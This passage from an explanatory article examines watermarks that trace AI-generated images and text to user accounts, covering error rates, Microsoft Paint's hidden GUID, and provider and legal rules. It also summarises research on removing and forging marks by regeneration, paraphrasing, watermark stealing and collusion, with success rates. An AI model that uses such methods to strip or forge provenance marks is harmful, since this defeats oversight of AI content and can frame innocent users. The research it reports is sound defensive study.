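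Neither error rate is the probability that Alice's account didn't make the picture. To estimate that probability, the court would also need to consider how likely it was, before the match, that the picture came from this provider and from her account. It would have to consider deliberate forgery separately, because the error rates cover only accidents.

A match on all 64 bits is much stronger evidence than a match on 58, so an expert should report the number of matching bits and how closely the next-best account matched. The expert should also name the software and computer used, because a defense expert using another computer could get a different string from the same file. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that some decoded bits changed between computers with different processor types, which converted colors slightly differently.

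The most useful figure for Alice would be how often the system wrongly names her in particular. The provider could measure this by running the decoder on millions of unmarked pictures, including some edited the same way as the one in evidence, and counting how often her account comes up.

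## Can a mark be removed or forged?

The error rates so far cover accidents, but people can also tamper with marks on purpose. A user who wants to stay untraceable may try to remove a mark, and someone trying to frame another customer may try to forge one. Researchers have done both with many kinds of mark.

### What ordinary edits do

The best image marks survive nearly all the edits that ordinary users make. Gowal and colleagues detected SynthID-O in 99.98% of photographs after everyday edits of random strength, and in 98.06% after the harshest combinations of edits, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The information that identifies an account is easier to lose than the mark itself. When they looked for the mark by comparing the 136 payload bits with one known payload, the detection rate after the harshest combinations fell to about 92%.

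Searching for an unknown account requires a stricter test than detecting that a picture is AI-generated. If the bits read from unmarked pictures were as random as coin flips, about 87 of 136 would have to match for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. To search a billion accounts with at most a 1% chance of any accidental match, the provider would have to require 107. Some edited pictures would therefore still be recognizable as AI-generated but not traceable to an account. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) counts a mark as removed if the detector finds no mark or if the software extracts the wrong information. The second outcome is enough for a user who only wants to stay anonymous.

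Text marks are more fragile. *VOW* (2026) presents a new text watermark and compares it with several older ones after replacing 30% of the eligible words with synonyms. When the passages were long enough, most of the marks could still be detected in more than 85% of them, at a false-positive rate of 1%. OpenAI's textGrain seems to do worse, as Rijo reports that detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed.

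### Regenerating a picture

*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks that add random noise to a marked picture and then use a generative model to reconstruct it. The noise destroys the mark, and the model restores what people can see. The attacker needs neither the key nor the detector. The attacks succeeded on more than 99% of pictures for three of the four marks tested. The fourth, StegaStamp, failed only under much heavier noise, which removes more detail from the picture. Adding StegaStamp also changes a picture more, by almost ten brightness levels on a scale of 255, compared with two or three for the other marks.

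For marks that make only small changes to pixel values, the team proved that a better detector can't solve the problem. Every possible detector obeys this limit:

miss rate ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − f) − s)

Here, f is the false-positive rate, Φ is the function that turns a position on the bell curve into a probability, and s is the size of the mark divided by the size of the noise. If the mark and the noise are the same size, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% misses at least 91% of the marked pictures. If the mark is three times as large as the noise, the minimum miss rate drops to 25%. A provider can therefore resist the attack with a stronger mark, but viewers may notice it.

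The proof compares regenerated pictures that once had a mark with regenerated pictures that never had one. It doesn't show that either kind will pass for an untouched picture.

The proof does not cover some newer marks because they influence the whole composition of a picture. These marks shape the random noise from which an image generator starts. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, tried the 2023 attack on one such mark and removed it from only 2 of 186 pictures, but three of the other attacks they tried removed it every time.

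### The argument that no strong mark is possible

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that this contest has no permanent winner on the provider's side. They call a mark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without clearly reducing quality. Their theorem makes two assumptions about the attacker:

- The attacker can judge whether an altered output answers the prompt as well as the original did.
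- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, when repeated, can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

Under these assumptions, no mark is strong. The attacker keeps making small random changes and discards any that lower the quality. A detector with few false positives must find no mark in nearly all good answers written without the key, so marked answers are only a small part of the good ones. A long enough random walk among good answers will almost certainly end outside that part. Keeping the key secret doesn't help, since the attacker never needs to know which answers are marked.

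Both assumptions are plausible for essays. A model that can write a good essay can usually grade one, and a much weaker public model can suggest small changes. The student also needs only an essay that would get the same grade. Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text marks, including the green-list rule. Average detection scores, which had ranged from 3.5 to 8.2, fell to between 0.7 and 1.6, too low to count as evidence of a mark. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the originals only slightly better.

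The second assumption is harder to satisfy when the attacker needs something specific. A blackmailer with a fake photograph of a particular woman has to keep her face, her surroundings and whatever makes the picture damaging, which leaves fewer acceptable versions to move between. Goonatilake and Ateniese's random walk removed the mark from all 123 images in one test, but in a separate sample of 100, only 47 stayed within the researchers' limit on how much the picture could change.

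The theorem also doesn't imply that removing a mark takes few resources. Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker marks can still make misuse more expensive or inconvenient, but write that these marks "will not foil a determined attacker."

### Contest results and deployed marks

In 2024 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a contest called "Erasing the Invisible". It had two tracks, each with 300 watermarked pictures, and contestants knew which watermarking methods the organizers had used only in the first. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) reports the winning team's results. After the team's attacks, the detectors found marks in 3.7% of the pictures in the first track and 4.3% in the second, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so hiding the methods had given the marks almost no protection.

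Even the entry that came fifth out of 65, described in *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), removed the mark from all 150 of its test pictures. The mark was a version of StegaStamp, which had best resisted regeneration a year earlier. Contestants had an advantage over many real attackers because they could submit up to five times a day and see their scores.

SynthID, Google's deployed mark, has also failed against deliberate attacks. In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried nine attacks on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 and used Gemini to check for SynthID after each one. Eight attacks removed the mark from all 20 pictures. The ninth, a weak form of regeneration, removed it from none. That fits Google's account of its defenses, because Gowal and colleagues had specifically tested SynthID against weak, off-the-shelf regeneration. With only 20 pictures,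 a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%. Even so, a provider can't count on the mark surviving a determined attacker.

The new attack also removes the payload. Across eight other image marks, Cao and colleagues found that an average of 90% to 95% of bits could still be read correctly after five kinds of ordinary edit. After the new attack, 53% could, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

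Someone who wants to remove a mark from text can paraphrase it. According to *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (2024), simple edits such as swapping words evaded detection less than 20% of the time. Paraphrases by ordinary language models succeeded 61.8% to 86.1% of the time, and those by models trained specifically for evasion succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. *Watermark under Fire* (2024), a larger comparison, tested ten text marks, including Google's SynthID-Text. According to Tamim and Khan's *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), that comparison found that moderate paraphrasing cut the detection rate for SynthID-Text from 99.8% to 49.8%, and that one pass through ChatGPT cut the rate for every mark to below 30%. Tamim and Khan's own experiments add little because their detectors missed 70% to 83% of the marked texts before any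 edits were made.

In *Vaporizer* (2026), the best attack removed SynthID-Text from only 14% of samples, but the study used a strict test for removal. It counted a mark as removed only if the detection score fell below 0.5. Unmarked text averages about 0.5 in SynthID's standard scoring, so many texts that never had a mark would have counted as still marked. In the *VOW* experiments, by contrast, none of the marks was reliably detectable after GPT-5.6 Luna had paraphrased the passages.

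### What remains after removal

Removing a mark can leave new evidence. Goonatilake and Ateniese trained software to recognize pictures that had passed through each of six removal attacks. It caught at least 99% of them and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary pictures. They then tested five of the attacks more strictly, on 150 marked pictures each. An attack counted as successful on a picture only if it removed the mark, kept the picture close to the original and avoided being recognized.

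| Kind of attack | Mark removed | Picture close to original | Attack not recognized | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct changes to pixels | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Regeneration, 2023 version | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided regeneration | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes to the picture's compressed form | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walk | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Only one picture in 750 passed. This result is more useful to somebody investigating a single suspicious picture than to a platform, because a 1% false-positive rate is far too high for screening everything on a platform. The software had learned from examples of each attack, so it might not recognize a new one. Stronger JPEG compression also reduced the detection rate for one attack to about 75%.

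This evidence can show that somebody processed the picture to remove a mark, which is a reason for suspicion, but it cannot identify an account because the payload is gone.

The payload sometimes survives an attack that appears to have destroyed it. In one of Cao and colleagues' video tests, software read only 17% of the bits correctly after an attack. Guessing would get 50% right, so the attack had mostly swapped ones and zeros. Flipping every bit would make 83% correct, which might be enough to identify an account.

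A picture can also end up with the wrong company's mark. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) shows that adding a second watermark can erase or overwhelm the first, so whoever marks a picture last can plausibly claim to have made it. This could happen by accident if Alice makes her flood picture in one AI tool and Mallory sharpens it in another, because the second tool may replace Alice's number with Mallory's. The picture would still be marked as AI-generated, but the mark would lead to Mallory, who only edited it.

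### Learning to imitate a mark

Forgery is possible because a mark has to leave a regular pattern, which an observer can learn from enough examples. If the green-list rule makes a model choose "fast" over "quick" 88% of the time after a certain word, an observer would see "fast" about 88 times in 100 examples instead of about 50, a difference far too large to be chance. Once the observer knows enough of these preferences, they can have another model copy them.

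In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) automated this kind of learning. They could forge or remove several leading text marks with an average success rate above 80%, using less than $50 of queries to the marked model.

Those marks used the same key for every customer, so the researchers could collect as many examples as they wanted. If Alice has her own key, Eve, who wants to frame her, can't do this because she can't write prompts from Alice's account. She has to rely on what Alice publishes. Aremu and colleagues give some idea of how much text Eve might need. They trained software to tell which of 16 simulated accounts had written a text, without access to keys or a detector. It was right 11.3% of the time with 100 labeled texts per account and 73% of the time with 4,000, compared with 6.25% for guessing. They point out that recognizing a pattern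 is not the same as imitating it, but a company that publishes thousands of AI-written articles is probably more exposed than a private customer.

Some image marks can be forged from a single example. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2025) used one marked picture and an unrelated public model to transfer the mark to real photographs or to new AI images. They forged marks that shape a generator's starting noise. Marks of this type had resisted the 2023 regeneration attack because the pattern runs through the whole picture, but this also lets another model recover a usable copy of the pattern.

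A public detector can also help forgers. In *VOW*, software without the key queried a detector about individual word choices while it composed a text. For two marks, all 1,000 of its forgeries passed as genuine, and for a third, 902 did. A detector that returns only a yes or no for a whole document gives forgers less information.

Forgery is much more dangerous for attribution marks than for marks that only label content as AI-generated. If Eve forges a general mark onto a real photograph, people may wrongly dismiss the photograph as fake. But if she copies Alice's account mark onto a threatening image, a detector working as designed will read a payload that exactly matches Alice's entry in the account table. Alice's only evidence in her defense may be that the image is missing from her account history, and she would need the provider to have kept that history and to disclose it.

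The possibility of forgery also gives guilty customers a defense. If a lawyer can show that outsiders know how to copy a provider's marks, a customer who made the image can claim that someone framed him.

### Defenses against forgery

One defense against forgery is to use several keys. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the provider chooses a key at random for each request, and the detector accepts content only if exactly one key matches. An attacker who learns from outputs marked with different keys tends to produce forgeries with traces of several keys, which the detector rejects. In the paper's experiments, this cut the forgery success rate from nearly 100% to 2%.

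The defense depends on the attacker being unable to sort the examples by key. It also needs adapting for accounts, because if Alice had just one key, everything Eve collected from her would carry the same pattern and the defense would fail. The provider would have to give Alice several keys and choose among them at random. With four keys each, a billion customers would need four billion keys, so each search would take four times as long and have four times as many chances of an accidental match.

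Google instead ties the mark to the picture, training SynthID so that a pattern lifted from one image is less likely to work on another. Gowal and colleagues don't publish a success rate for forgery, so it is hard to tell how well this works. They also suggest that a provider store a fingerprint of every picture it generates, and accept a mark only if the marked picture resembles one it generated. Eve's threatening image would then fail unless Alice had made something similar. This check could expose many forgeries that the mark alone would not, but the provider has to pay for the storage and keep a record of what everyone makes. If it deletes old fingerprints, it can no longer check old pictures. The check also wouldn't help if Mallory made a small but defamatory change to a picture that Alice did generate.

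Digital signatures offer the strongest protection against forgery. Only the provider has the private key that creates them, so Eve can't sign a new text, however many examples she collects. The tracking dots on printed pages had no such protection. But a signature hidden in the wording of a text has to survive intact, and in *VOW*'s tests the signature-based mark failed after synonym replacement and after paraphrasing. It also needed long passages and made the writing noticeably worse. Signatures in Content Credentials don't need long passages, but a screenshot usually removes them.

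### When users combine their copies

Several customers can also work together. Suppose that Alice and Bob receive the same picture with different payloads:

- Alice: 1 0 1 1 0
- Bob: 1 1 0 1 0

The payloads differ only in the second and third positions. Alice and Bob can compare their copies to find where the pictures differ, then choose either version in each place. This lets them produce the payload 10010 or 11110, either of which could be Carol's.

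Dan Boneh and James Shaw set out the standard theory of this problem in *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data* (1998). They assume that colluders can change only the positions where their copies differ, because they can't find the others. This is called the marking assumption. Fingerprinting codes rely on it. Here is a small one for three accounts:

| Account | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
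| Alice | 1111 | 1111 |
| Bob | 0000 | 1111 |
| Carol | 0000 | 0000 |

The provider shuffles the eight positions in the same secret order for everyone. When it finds a blended copy, it restores the original order. Any 1 in block 1 must have come from Alice, since nobody else has one there. Any 0 in block 2 must have come from Carol. If neither appears, the payload is 0000 1111 and the provider names Bob.

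Alice and Carol might try to frame Bob. Their payloads differ in all eight positions, so they can choose every bit, but they don't know which four positions belong to block 2. They have a one in 70 chance of guessing correctly. With ten positions in each block, the chance would be one in 184,756.

This design becomes far too long with many accounts. Gábor Tardos found a shorter one in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003). For each position, the provider secretly picks a probability and uses it to decide at random whether each account gets a 1 or a 0. To trace a blended copy, it gives every account a score, which rises when the account's bit agrees with the copy and falls when it doesn't. Agreeing on a rare bit counts for more. Innocent accounts tend to stay near zero, while at least one colluder ends up with a high score. The required length is:

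length = 100 × c² × ln(1/ε)

Here, c is the largest number of colluders the code can handle, and ε is the chance of accusing any particular innocent account. Suppose a provider has a billion accounts and accepts a 1% chance of accusing anyone innocent, so that ε is one in 100 billion. The code would then need about 10,000 bits to handle two colluders and about 250,000 to handle ten. Later versions for large groups need roughly a twentieth as many bits, which is still about 12,500 for ten colluders. The largest image payload in InvisMark is 256 bits. Tardos also proved that the length of any such code must grow at least with the square of c.

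These codes suit a film studio that sends the same film to many cinemas. AI outputs usually differ anyway. If Alice and Bob each ask for a picture of a flood, they get different pictures, and comparing them reveals little about where the marks are. Comparison becomes a risk when a provider puts different marks on nearly identical content. This could happen if two accounts, perhaps opened by the same person, upload the same photograph and ask for the same tiny correction.

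Gowal and colleagues recommend that the same prompt and random seed always produce exactly the same marked picture, so that nobody can compare two versions. Account marks conflict with this advice, because if Alice and Bob use the same prompt and seed, their pictures will be identical except for the marks. The provider could prevent this by choosing the seed itself and never reusing it.

The marking assumption can fail in the colluders' favor as well. A neural network spreads each bit over the whole picture, so blending two copies may damage even the bits that are the same in both. Regeneration can damage every bit. A code can tolerate some errors, but it can't identify an account from bits that are close to random.

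With text, colluders don't need to compare anything, because they can paste together paragraphs from several accounts. The design in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* takes this into account.

### Do offenders remove marks?

Attribution marks catch only people who don't remove them, but many offenders probably won't try. Some don't know the mark exists, some are in a hurry, and some don't expect anyone to investigate. A case involving printer dots provides some evidence for this. Whoever printed the fake Pokémon prototypes left dots with 2024 dates on the cards, twenty years after newspapers reported on the dots and six years after free software for masking them appeared.

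That is one case, and none of the removal studies measured how often real offenders try. Offenders' ignorance of watermarks is also weak protection, because it can disappear quickly, and a website could offer removal to people who know nothing about them. Cao and colleagues' faster attack takes half a second per picture, so the computing cost would be trivial. Camera fingerprints are harder to escape than printer dots, but nobody has had much reason to build a popular service for removing either. If AI marks led police to customers, people would have a reason to build one for AI content.

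The people who remain traceable would then include careless harassers, impulsive teenagers and nearly all the customers who had done nothing wrong, but few organized fraudsters. A provider could still solve a useful number of cases this way, particularly those involving someone the victim knows. The share of all marked pictures that the system can trace would be a poor measure of its success, because the people who make the pictures that matter most have the best reason to remove the mark.

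Some offenders never have to remove a mark, because an openly released model lets them skip any separate watermarking step. Marks that a developer builds into the model, like OmniMark's, are harder to avoid, but people can choose a model without them. The removal attack in *MarkNull* relies on a public model that adds no mark. Someone with the skill and equipment to run that attack could often use such a model to make the picture instead, without opening an account.

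## Which providers and laws link AI outputs to accounts today?

Microsoft's Paint and Photos programs hide a new number in each picture they generate with AI, and Microsoft collects the information it would need to trace that number to an account. OpenAI and Anthropic say their marks hold no details about the user, and there is no public evidence that Google's marks distinguish one user from another. The European Union requires only a sign that content came from AI. California, China and India also require some kind of unique identifier, but it doesn't have to name the user.

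### The number in a Paint picture

In *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, Xusheng Li (2026), a developer at the software company Vector 35, reverse-engineered the two programs' AI features. Paint can stamp a small Copilot logo in the corner of a picture, and users can turn the logo off. But the file that adds it, Watermarker.dll, is 1.67 megabytes, which seemed far too large for that job. Li found that the file also contains a second function, which hides data in the pixels, and that turning off the logo does not affect it.

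On a Copilot+ PC, a Windows computer with a chip for running AI models, Paint can generate a picture on the computer itself. It still has to contact Microsoft first. Li's analysis, together with reports by CyberInsider and Office Watch, *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* (2026), gives this sequence:

1. Paint sends the prompt and the chosen style to a Microsoft server, which checks them for forbidden content.
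2. The server returns a revised prompt and two identifiers. One, the promptGenerationId, stands for the prompt. The other, the watermarkId, is meant for the picture.
3. The computer generates the picture and checks it for harmful content.
4. Paint hides the watermarkId in the pixels.
5. Paint attaches Content Credentials, which contain the same watermarkId.

If Paint can't hide the number, it reports an error and withholds the picture. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* explains that Photos logs the error but still delivers the picture, so a missing mark on a Photos picture doesn't prove that somebody removed it. Paint also limits AI pictures to file formats that can hold Content Credentials, such as PNG and JPEG.

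The watermarkId is a GUID, a 16-byte number that two computers will practically never both issue. Before hiding it, Paint adds a fixed byte at the front and a checksum at the end, which is the remainder when the sum of the GUID's bytes is divided by 256. The result is 144 bits long, and Paint has to place each bit in the picture at least three times. In a test on a 512 by 512 picture, the mark changed 193,376 of the 262,144 pixels, or about 74%, according to Office Watch. That percentage doesn't measure how visible the mark is, because a pixel counts as changed even if its brightness moves by a single level.

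This design makes accidental false attribution very unlikely. Random bits from an unmarked picture would have the right first byte and a matching checksum only once in 65,536 tries, and even then they would almost certainly form a GUID that Microsoft had never issued. If Microsoft had issued a trillion GUIDs, a random 16-byte number would match one less than once in a trillion trillion tries. A badly damaged mark should therefore match no customer rather than the wrong one.

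Deliberate forgery is a bigger concern. Paint writes the mark on the customer's own computer, so any secret the method uses must be there too, and a skilled person could extract it. The checksum wouldn't stop a forger, because anyone can add up 16 bytes. If Alice posts a Paint picture with its Content Credentials intact, Eve could read the GUID from them and try to write it into her own picture. Microsoft could expose the forgery by comparing Eve's picture with Alice's prompt, but only if it had kept the prompt.

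The Content Credentials list the watermarking method as "com.microsoft.invismark.1", which suggests Microsoft's InvisMark. But the code Li describes has a simple checksum and repeated bits instead of InvisMark's error-correcting code. Paint may use a different version under the same name, so the recovery rates that Xu and colleagues measured may not apply to Paint.

### Can Microsoft trace the number to an account?

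According to Microsoft's help page *Use Image Creator in Paint to generate AI art*, users must sign in with a Microsoft account to use the feature. Microsoft also requires this for the features that run on Copilot+ PCs, which it says need an internet connection for safety. The company collects "device and user identifiers" along with prompts to prevent abuse, but does not store the pictures.

Microsoft therefore receives the prompt, learns who sent it and issues the GUID in a single exchange. Saving the three together would be enough to let it trace a picture. Li could not determine from studying Paint whether Microsoft does this, because any such record would be on Microsoft's servers. Logging this would be ordinary for a company, but no one outside Microsoft has confirmed it.

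Many reports claimed more than the evidence supports. 0dev's *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Hidden 128-Bit Device Identifiers in AI Images* described the GUID as a GDID, a permanent identifier for a Windows installation. The Chinese news site DoNews made the same mistake in *微软画图与照片应用被曝嵌入AI图片GUID标识符* (2026), an article labelled as written by an AI model. The names look alike, and GDIDs had recently been in the news because one had helped investigators connect online activity to a particular computer. CyberInsider and Tom's Hardware distinguish the two, and CyberInsider adds that the GUID appears to be unique to one generation. Office Watch calls it a "per image and per user tracking tag". The "per image" part is right, but Li's findings don't show a number that stays the same for one user.

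Strangers could link Alice's pictures to one another if they all carried the same permanent number, but not if the number changes each time. But Paint sends Microsoft the previous promptGenerationId with each new request, which, as Office Watch points out, lets Microsoft link consecutive prompts in a session.

Tom's Hardware, by contrast, understates the purpose of Paint's two watermarks when it says both merely identify AI pictures. The same label in every picture would be enough for that, so a separate number for each picture must have some further use. That use need not be surveillance. The number could help recover lost Content Credentials, which is InvisMark's original purpose.

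The Register gives a more careful account in an article that nicolaasjan reposted on a security forum in *Microsoft AI watermarks in Paint and Photos are linked to user IDs*. According to the article, Microsoft could in theory identify users from the watermark if it associates each prompt with the person who sent it, a condition that the post's headline omits.

Microsoft's help pages describe the sign-in, the data collection and the Content Credentials, but they don't mention the GUID, how long the company keeps records of it or who may look it up. Office Watch also notes that Microsoft hasn't disclosed how long it keeps the link between prompts and GUIDs. DoNews wrote on August 26, five days after Li's post, that the company had not officially responded.

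It is also unclear how far the practice extends. Office Watch expects the same kind of number in Copilot across Microsoft 365, but Li examined only Paint and Photos. For Microsoft 365, Microsoft describes metadata that can include the AI model, the app and the time, none of which identifies an individual user. This metadata stays in the file even when the user turns visible watermarks off.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

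OpenAI puts Content Credentials and Google's SynthID watermark in images from ChatGPT and from its API, the service through which other companies use its models. It also adds SynthID to audio and Content Credentials to PDFs. It marks ChatGPT's text only in the European Union, using its own textGrain method, but API customers anywhere can turn on text marks. OpenAI says none of these signals includes details about the user, the organization or the prompt.

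OpenAI's wording rules out a name or an email address, and probably an account number, but it doesn't clearly rule out a number for each request. Microsoft's GUID contains no details about the user either, since it is just a random number. There is no sign of such a number in the pixels or text of OpenAI's outputs, but the Content Credentials do have one, because the C2PA standard gives every manifest a unique label built around a random number. OpenAI could log that label with the account, as could any other company that uses the standard. But the label is only in the metadata, whereas Microsoft also puts its number in the pixels.

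Anyone can upload a picture, recording or PDF to OpenAI's public checker, which reports whether it found one of the company's signals. The result doesn't identify who made the content. OpenAI doesn't store the uploads unless the law requires it, and it doesn't train on them. The text detector isn't public, and universities and similar institutions have to apply to use it. OpenAI is starting with a small group that includes Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich, one of the three researchers who showed in 2024 that outsiders could forge text watermarks.

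Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a watermark in text from all supported models worldwide, including text that customers get through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Pictures and other supported files receive Content Credentials. On some older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

Masnick (2026) argues in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* that the coverage of Anthropic's watermark looks broader than European law requires, though he finds the company's reasons more understandable than some of its critics do. Anthropic, like OpenAI, says its text watermark contains no information about the user. Even if every Claude text were marked, the marks could not be used to identify a user if they were all the same.

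Anthropic offers a free public checker for Content Credentials, but it restricts its text detector to organizations such as regulators, news media, researchers and law enforcement, and to selected companies that must check their own output. A police officer with access could learn that Claude had probably processed a threatening letter, but would still need Anthropic's records to find the account.

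A customer cannot easily tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic secretly gives each account its own key, because text marked with a personal key looks the same as text marked with a shared one. Researchers with access to a detector could test this by submitting texts from many accounts and timing the answers. A detector that had to try hundreds of millions of keys would need a great deal of computing for every check, so quick answers would suggest that most customers share a key. For now, the companies' own statements are better evidence, and they suggest that most customers share a key.

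Google is harder to assess. The 136-bit payload in SynthID's partner version could hold a 128-bit GUID like Microsoft's, but nobody has shown that Google assigns numbers to individual users.

*Google Lets Users Hide AI Watermarks on Generated Images* (Park, 2026) presents evidence only that Google can recognize its own AI images. However, it compares the hidden data that remains when users turn off Google's visible mark to "a hidden serial number", which suggests a different number in each file. The public can ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether a picture carries SynthID, Google's hidden mark, but a yes or no doesn't reveal what data the mark contains. Masnick adds that Google already appears to mark Gemini's text in a similar way to Anthropic.

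### European law and its code of practice

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026. It requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Some systems are exempt, such as tools that only help with standard editing. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

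A zero-bit watermark could meet this requirement, because Article 50 concerns whether AI made the content, not who used the AI. Office Watch and Tom's Hardware both point out that Microsoft goes beyond the requirement by giving each prompt a separate number. But the Act doesn't forbid such a number. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, include watermarks, metadata, logging and fingerprints among the techniques that providers may use.

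The limits come mainly from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. If Microsoft can connect a GUID to Alice, the GUID is personal data when Microsoft holds it. The company then needs a lawful reason to keep it, may not keep it longer than that reason requires, and has to give Alice a copy of her data if she asks. Paint users in Europe could therefore test whether Microsoft keeps the link by requesting their account records and checking whether these include the GUIDs from their pictures. Finding the GUIDs would confirm that it does, but a reply without them would be inconclusive, since Microsoft might argue that it had deleted the records or could no longer connect them to the user.

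OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, finished in June 2026, that explains how companies can comply with Article 50. According to nicolaasjan's repost of an article from The Register, Microsoft is among at least 190 providers that have agreed to follow Europe's transparency rules. Code snippets and answers shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words) would be the hardest texts to trace, and OpenAI says signatories don't have to watermark them.

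The code is also why both companies are opening their text detectors to selected outsiders. The risk to users' privacy depends on what the detectors return. If a detector returns only "marked" or "not marked", a newsroom that checks an anonymous essay learns nothing about its author. If it returned a fixed number unique to each account, any organization with access could group anonymous writing by author without requesting records from the provider.

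### California's identifier

California's AI Transparency Act directly addresses what a detector may reveal. A 2025 amendment moved its start date to August 2, 2026, the same day as Article 50. The act applies to companies whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users. It covers images, video and audio, but not text.

The company has to put a hidden disclosure in everything such a system generates. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must contain four things, or link to a permanent website that has them:

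- the company's name
- the name and version of the AI system
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content
- a unique identifier

The Act doesn't define "unique identifier" or require the company to connect it to a user. A company could put a random number in each picture's file and keep no record of it. But Microsoft's GUID fits the requirement closely. The hidden disclosure must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. Metadata alone would be unlikely to meet that standard, which gives companies a reason to put the identifier in the pixels. Press reports compared Microsoft's number only with European law, under which it looks excessive, but it may be close to what California's legislature asked for. Microsoft has not explained why it adds the number.

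The Act also requires each company to offer a free public detector. The detector must show any *system provenance data* it finds, meaning information, such as the type of service that made the content, that nobody could reasonably associate with a particular user. It must not show *personal provenance data*, which includes personal information and unique device, system or service information that somebody could reasonably associate with a particular user.

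If the company keeps no record of who received which identifier, the identifier is not personal, and the detector can show it. But if the company does keep that record, the identifier could count as personal provenance data, because the company can associate it with a user even though Bob can't. The company would then have to put an identifier in the picture and stop its own detector from displaying it. That reading seems to fit the rule's purpose, but the wording leaves room to argue about whose ability to make the association counts.

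The Act also gives some protection to people who check pictures. A company may not collect or keep personal information about people who use its detector, except the contact details of those who send feedback and agree to be contacted. It may keep submitted content only for as long as complying with the Act requires, and may not keep any personal provenance data found in it. Bob can therefore check the flood picture without the company adding his visit to a file on him or Alice.

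These limits apply to the detector, not to the company's other records. The Act doesn't stop a provider from keeping an account table or limit how long the provider can keep it. Companies that break the Act face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

### China's content numbers

China's labeling measures, in effect since September 1, 2025, require providers to put a hidden label in the metadata of AI-generated files. The label marks the content as AI-generated and includes the provider's name or code and a content number that the provider assigns. The government also encourages digital watermarks but doesn't require them.

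The content number identifies a file, not a person, but China's 2022 rules on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other AI-generated media) already require providers to keep logs and verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card. An investigator with an intact file could therefore read the provider's code and the content number, then ask the provider who requested the content. If the provider logged the number with the account, this could lead to a verified identity, whereas a Microsoft account may lead only to a made-up email address. The labeling measures don't expressly require providers to store the number and the account together.

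Online platforms must also check the metadata of uploaded files for a label. If a platform finds that the content is AI-generated, or likely to be, it warns viewers and adds its own name or code and its own content number to the metadata. In the flood example, such a label could lead to Mallory, who posted the picture, as well as to Alice, who generated it, while an attribution mark from the AI tool alone would not lead to Mallory.

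The measures set one explicit retention period. Users can ask for content without a *visible* label if they accept responsibility for labeling it themselves, but the provider must then keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the content. This rule covers the content viewers are most likely to mistake for real.

A file that loses its metadata also loses the content number. China addresses this partly by banning anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels, or providing tools for others to do so. The ban may discourage companies from selling such tools, but it won't restore a lost number.

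### India's identifier for the tool

India's rules for online companies, as amended in February 2026, require any company that offers a tool for creating or altering synthetic media to label the results and, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or another record of origin that includes a unique identifier. The company must not let users remove or suppress the identifier.

India requires a unique identifier in AI content, but the rules do not require one for each user. The identifier has to identify the company's "computer resource", which means the system that made or altered the content. One number for a whole service might be enough, and millions of users could share it.

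India instead identifies users through the provider's other records. Companies must warn users that they can lose their accounts over unlawful synthetic content and that, where the law allows, the company can disclose their identity to a victim who complains. India's older rules require companies to keep registration details for 180 days after a user closes an account and to answer a lawful written order from investigators within 72 hours. Even if every picture from a service carries the same identifier, the company can still identify the user if it can find the request or upload in its logs.

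### Identifiers, accounts and retention compared

| Provider or law | Identifier used or required | Does it lead to an account? | Who can read it? | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Paint and Photos | New GUID for each generation, in the pixels and the Content Credentials | Possibly. Microsoft collects the necessary data but hasn't confirmed that it keeps the link | Anyone can read the copy in the metadata. Microsoft hasn't disclosed who can look up the account | Not disclosed |
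| OpenAI | None known in watermarks. Unique label in each C2PA manifest | No user details in the signals. No public evidence of a link through the manifest label | Public checker for images, audio and PDFs. Approved institutions for text | Checker uploads not stored unless the law requires it |
| Anthropic | None known in the text watermark. Unique label in each C2PA manifest | No user details in the text watermark. No public evidence of a link through the manifest label | Public checker for files. Approved organizations for text | No period given for any link to an account |
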